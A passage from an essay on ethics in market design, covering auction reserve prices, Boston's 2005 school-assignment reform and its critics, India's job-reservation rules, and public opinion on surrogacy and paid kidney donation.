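Li defends this division of labour partly by arguing that economists have no special skill in ethics, and that philosophers, who do, seldom settle their deepest disputes. Engineers don't wait for philosophers to agree, because people can judge a bridge by its cost, safety and durability without knowing whether its designer is a utilitarian. But Li thinks market designers can't ignore ethics. There are far too many possible rules to study them all, and an economist who doesn't say what she is looking for will look for whatever her profession is used to, such as revenue.

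### Two advisers and an auction

Li shows the difference in an invented conversation. Solomon, an official, wants to auction an object to one of two buyers. He cares about the seller's revenue and about efficiency, which here means giving the object to the buyer who values it most. His first adviser, Jeremy, wants to maximise total preference satisfaction. His second, Isaiah, practises informed neutrality.

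Both advisers know that a reserve price, below which the seller refuses to sell, can raise revenue but sometimes leaves the object unsold. Suppose each buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $120, the object is worth nothing to the seller, and the winner pays the other buyer's bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.

| | No reserve | Reserve of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 100% | 75% |
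| Seller's average revenue | $40 | $50 |
| Buyers' average gain, combined | $40 | $20 |
| Total | $80 | $70 |

Jeremy says that if every dollar counts equally, Solomon should want the larger total. If he still cares about revenue, he must think a dollar counts more for the seller than for a buyer, and they should work out how much more. With these numbers, the reserve is right only if the seller's dollar counts more than twice as much as a buyer's. Solomon has never thought about this and doesn't know where to begin.

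Isaiah tells Solomon only what he would give up with each choice. He adds that revenue can matter for reasons other than total welfare, since the seller may have worked hard on the object and deserve to be paid for it. Jeremy could reply that if Solomon picks the reserve price, he is acting as if the seller's dollar counted double. That is true, but Solomon can defend his choice by what the seller deserves, and he need not give the seller's dollar the same weight in his next decision.

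Solomon then mentions that buyer A probably values the object more than buyer B. Jeremy suggests favouring B, so that A would have to bid, say, $110 to beat B's $100. When Solomon says this seems unfair, Jeremy answers that "fairness doesn't come into it". Isaiah points out that the rule treats equal bids unequally but makes the two buyers' prospects more equal, and asks which kind of fairness Solomon has in mind. Solomon remembers that A needs the object for a device that will cure his chronic illness, and says he will have to think more about fairness.

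Both buyers also want to keep their valuations secret. Jeremy would measure how much they care by seeing what they would pay for privacy. Isaiah objects that they might want privacy in that procedure too, and suggests requiring some privacy instead. In an auction where the price climbs until one buyer drops out, nobody learns how high the winner would have gone, but both buyers have to take part at the same time.

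Isaiah's client is easy to advise because Solomon alone has the authority to decide, and he recognises his own values when somebody describes them. Li also limits neutrality to "reasonable" moral views, so somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. His tests are whether a standard is coherent, survives reflection, roughly fits our intuitions and matters to the people involved. A designer who applies these tests badly, or asks the wrong people, will leave something important out of her report, and officials may then decide without considering it.

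### What Boston changed in 2005

The economist Zoë Hitzig thinks something like this happened in Boston. Until 2005 the city assigned students to schools by immediate acceptance, which fills places from first choices before second ones. In October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* story about the system's weaknesses, school officials discussed it with the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Roth and Sönmez.

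Boston school officials doubted that parents were disguising their preferences. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) recounts an exchange with them. Asked which elementary school was the most popular, the officials named the Lyndon. Asked whether every family nearby listed it first, they said of course not, because you could not get in without priority. Their answer suggested that some parents were in fact disguising their preferences.

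The records showed the same pattern. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families listed it first but only 45 listed it second. Families who expected not to get in had evidently left it off their lists, since listing it second gave them no chance of a place. A parents' group in the west of the city taught its members to reason this way, and the district suggested in its own guide that families consider less popular schools.

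Other families did not know the trick. Of 15,135 children, 2,910 had lists that began with two oversubscribed schools, which wasted the second choice, and 782 of these children got none of the schools they had listed. Abdulkadiroğlu and his co-authors calculated that 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school if their parents had crossed out the second one. That figure is a minimum, because the economists counted only a mistake they could recognise without knowing what a family wanted.

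Economists usually liked strategy-proof mechanisms because honest lists give better information, but in Boston the argument was about fairness. If getting a good school depends on ranking schools strategically, families with time and well-informed friends have an advantage, and a strategy-proof rule removes it. The subtitle of the 2006 paper calls this "equal access". In July 2005 the school committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance, and the four economists believed it was the first time anyone had made strategy-proofness a goal of public policy for reasons of fairness.

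### The normative gap

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, argues that equal access in this sense was not the kind of justice Boston had been trying to achieve. A federal court had ordered the city to desegregate its schools in 1974, and for decades the fight over school assignment had been about race and who got the good schools. The gap in her title is between what policymakers want and what an economic design aims for.

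Hitzig relies on political philosophers' distinction between ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society, and non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust one. If all children started with equal advantages and all schools were good, fairness might mostly require protecting families who rank schools honestly from those who rank them strategically, but those conditions did not hold in Boston. Hitzig thinks an algorithm can still put an elaborate ideal theory into practice, without the public ever having debated it as a theory of justice. She adds that this can take the politics out of a policy, leaving the people it affects with fewer ways to object on moral grounds.

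Stability, strategy-proofness and efficiency all concern families' lists and children's priorities. Suppose that Black and white families list different schools, perhaps because each family lists the ones nearby. An algorithm could then give every child a first choice and pass all three tests while leaving every school segregated, and an official who looked only at those tests would not notice.

The history supports Hitzig less well if she means that the economists displaced the city's racial aims. The school committee stopped using race in 1999, six years before the reform. According to WBUR (2024), the number of children attending racially diverse schools in Boston had already begun to fall by then, though the decline sped up afterwards. Deferred acceptance did not force the city to abandon integration either. Abdulkadiroğlu had shown that it can remain strategy-proof for students when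 schools have racial quotas. The city could have asked for a version with quotas if it had still wanted them and the law had allowed them.

The evidence for her claim that formal rules are harder to contest is mixed. The failure of the walk-zone priority took eight years to become public, which suggests that public scrutiny worked poorly. But the old system was no easier to understand, and only well-connected parents knew how it worked. Outsiders can at least re-run a written rule to find out what it does, and once economists had done this for the walk zones, people seemed to have no trouble bringing up race.

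Hitzig's case is most convincing on the phrase "equal access". To the economists it meant that no family would do worse by ranking schools honestly. A parent in a neighbourhood without good schools would probably have taken it to mean a fair chance at a good school, which the reform did not promise.

### Access and integration since then

England made the same change on a larger scale. Before 2008, 16 of its local authorities used immediate acceptance and 49 used deferred acceptance. The government then banned immediate acceptance, partly because parents who misunderstood it lost out. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2025), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, compared how admissions changed in the two groups. They judged schools by value-added, or how much a school improves its pupils' exam results. Poorer children already attended schools whose value-added was 10.4 percentage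 points lower than that of the schools richer children attended. The ban widened this gap by 0.8 points, or 1.3 where competition for places was strong.

Immediate acceptance discourages well-informed parents from listing schools their children might not get into. Some poorer families list such a school anyway, and with fewer rivals their children sometimes get in. When parents can safely list their true preferences, richer parents list it too. In England, poorer children's loss came largely through selective schools, which admit children by an entrance test that richer children are more likely to pass. The achievement gap between rich and poor pupils did not grow.

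Roth reported an earlier version of the study on his blog, Market Designer (2021), and described the harm to poorer families as an unintended consequence. The result counts against the argument made in Boston, but most Boston schools ranked applicants by siblings, distance and lottery, so an effect that works through entrance tests should be weaker there. Findings from other cities differ. In New Haven, researchers who allowed for parents' mistaken beliefs about their chances found that deferred acceptance would help families, especially poorer ones.

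Evidence from Boston suggests that the algorithm matters less than where the good schools are. In *Distance to Schools and Equal Access in School Choice Systems*, Laverde found that white children starting prekindergarten there went to higher-rated schools than Black children. The gap was no smaller than it would have been if the city had assigned children to neighbourhood schools. Longer journeys to the best schools kept many Black families from using the choices the system gave them.

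Address-based lists replaced the walk zones in 2014 and shortened journeys. But O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, found signs that the new plan reduced racial and geographic integration without creating neighbourhood schools. They considered the change modest and foreseeable in a segregated city. They also found that the lists for sixth grade began from schools with kindergartens and then dropped those without a sixth grade, so some neighbourhoods had fewer top schools to choose from than the policy had promised. This supports Hitzig's worry about contesting algorithms, since the mistake came to light in a study four years after the plan began.

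The MIT team measured diversity when it simulated the city's options, so by 2013 designers were doing roughly what Li recommends. Officials still chose a plan that kept children closer to home. If that was the wrong choice, the committee's priorities were more to blame than the economists' measurements.

How much to regret the loss depends on why one values integration. Angrist, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2024) found that travelling to a school outside the neighbourhood in Boston and New York still gives children more integrated schooling, but has little or no effect on test scores or college attendance. This is a reason to care less about integration for people who wanted it to raise achievement, but not for those who think citizens ought to grow up together.

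### Changing only what fails

Sönmez helped design the 2005 reform and lists it among the successes of his method, minimalist market design. The designer, whom he compares to a surgeon, repairs only what keeps an institution from fulfilling its own mission, so that mission is the standard of success. Sönmez developed the method for economists whom nobody has hired. The organisers of the medical match had asked Roth for help, so they were ready to listen. Sönmez expected no such invitations early in his career, and he looked for repairs that even officials attached to the existing system could accept.

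One of his cases is from India, where public employers rank job candidates by merit, often by exam scores. They reserve some posts for disadvantaged classes, leave the rest open to everyone, and may also have to give women a minimum number of posts within each group. In 1995 the Supreme Court set out a procedure for combining these protections. Suppose an employer has one reserved post and three open ones, and at least one of the open posts must go to a woman.

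| Candidate | Score | From a disadvantaged class? |
|---|---|---|
| Arjun | 95 | No |
| Vikram | 90 | No |
| Rohan | 88 | No |
| Chetan | 87 | Yes |
| Asha | 85 | Yes |
| Bina | 70 | No |

Arjun and Vikram got open posts, and Chetan got the reserved one. The last open post had to go to a woman. Under the 1995 procedure, women from disadvantaged classes could not benefit from the women's guarantee in open posts, so the post went to Bina instead of Asha. Asha had a better score and a stronger claim to protection, and she would have got the post if she had concealed her class.

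Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez proposed letting all women compete for the women's share of the open posts. This gives Asha the job and leaves the quotas unchanged. In December 2020 the Supreme Court, ruling on police recruitment in Uttar Pradesh, abandoned the old procedure and required essentially the same correction. Sönmez writes that the 1995 judgment had caused countless lawsuits and interrupted recruitment for 25 years.

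The correction doesn't depend on whether India should reserve posts at all. People who dislike quotas and people who want larger ones could both see that passing over Asha for Bina made no sense. Officials get nothing as definite from Li's method or Hitzig's criticism.

A designer using this method still has to get the mission from somewhere, though, and in Boston the mission changed over time. O'Brien and colleagues describe school choice there as partly a way to reduce segregation. A designer working from the plans of the 1980s would have found integration central to the mission, but officials in 2003 worked in a district that no longer assigned children by race. Minimalism offers no way to tell which was the real mission, and a designer who accepts whatever current officials want may make an unjust system run more smoothly.

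Kidney exchange, another of Sönmez's successes, suits the method well because it keeps the ban on payment and removes an obstacle the ban was not meant to create. But for many supporters of the ban, keeping money out is the goal, so no small repair consistent with their aims could allow a $45,000 payment to donors. A minimalist could still propose covering donors' lost wages, which most people on both sides accept.

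### What the public says

If the people with a stake in a rule disagree about its purpose, one might count how many hold each view. Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, surveyed about 2,200 people in four countries. Everyone read three stories about Maria, a married woman in the Philippines. In one, she is paid a year's average Filipino income to bear a child for a rich couple. In another, she earns the same by selling sex to a man from a rich country. In the third, she and her husband, who needs a kidney transplant he can't afford, exchange kidneys with a couple in a rich country whose insurer pays for the surgery.

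Each cell in the table gives the law at the time, the law respondents wanted, and their average answer, from 0 to 100, when asked whether the exchange was ethical.

| Country | Surrogacy | Prostitution | Global kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Illegal; most would allow it; 45 | Legal; most would allow it; 47 | Illegal; most would allow it; 70 |
| Spain | Illegal; most would allow it; 46 | Legal; evenly split; 38 | Closed to poor countries; most would allow it; 60 |
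| Philippines | No ban; most would allow it; 55 | Illegal; most would forbid it; 35 | No ban; most would allow it; 63 |
| United States | Legal in many states; most would allow it; 62 | Illegal almost everywhere; most would forbid it; 38 | Legal; most would allow it; 72 |

At least three-quarters of respondents in every country would allow the kidney exchange that European transplant officials had condemned. In the United States, opponents were also less likely to feel strongly about it: 61 per cent did, compared with 83 per cent of supporters. Support for surrogacy and kidney exchange was no higher among the young, so the bans probably do not reflect the moral views of an older generation. Roth and Wang suspect that organised groups, perhaps professional or religious ones, influence these laws while most people pay little attention.

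They also warn that answers depend on how a question is worded, and that people might vote differently after a campaign. The kidney story mentions that Maria's husband would get care at home afterwards, but leaves out the fears about trafficking or stolen funds that critics would raise. Respondents always read it last, after the stories about surrogacy and prostitution, which may have made it look better. Half of the Filipino respondents were under 25.

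None of the stories involves paying for an organ. Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis studied support for such payments in *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), a randomised survey of 2,666 Americans. They described different ways of paying donors and asked people whether they would support them if payment raised the number of transplants by various amounts. Many respondents supported payment and many others opposed it, regardless of how many transplants it would bring. About 20 per cent would switch to supporting payment if the increase was large enough.

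A trial showing how many kidneys payment brings in could settle the matter for that fifth of the public, whose votes might decide a close ballot. Evidence about supply will not change the others' minds, but evidence about fairness might. Respondents particularly disliked plans in which patients paid donors directly, and thought them unfair. Under plans like the one Held and colleagues propose, the government is the only buyer, so patients do not pay donors. Hild and Schmidhäuser suggest that markets would meet less resistance if they reduced the difference in wealth between buyers and sellers.

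### What a majority can settle

Opinion polls are good evidence about whether a rule will work, because both markets and bans need people's cooperation. Most Spaniards in the survey would allow surrogacy, which helps explain why Spanish couples go abroad for it and few of their neighbours object. Polls also give reason to doubt officials who say the public would never accept a reform.

Opinion surveys are much weaker evidence about what is right than about what people would allow. The Germans and Spaniards who answered Roth and Wang's survey distinguished the two, since most would allow surrogacy but the respondents' average rating of its ethics was below 50. Majorities have also changed their minds about lending at interest and same-sex marriage, and they cannot have been right both before and after.

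A majority may also be deciding a question in which its own members have nothing to lose. Stanford describes California's vote on horse meat as a case in which one group's repugnance restricted what another group could do, though the losers only had to eat something else. About one American in 3,400 is waiting for a kidney, so these patients could lose every vote on payment even if they had the stronger claim. The people most likely to sell are also a poor minority, so a majority that wanted cheap kidneys could harm them as much as one that banned sales.

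A vote gives a law authority that an economist's recommendation cannot. Someone who loses the vote may have a duty to obey the law, and a hospital director who objects to paid kidneys may have a duty not to sabotage the programme. But neither she nor a patient dying on the waiting list under a popular ban on payment has a duty to conclude that the majority is right.
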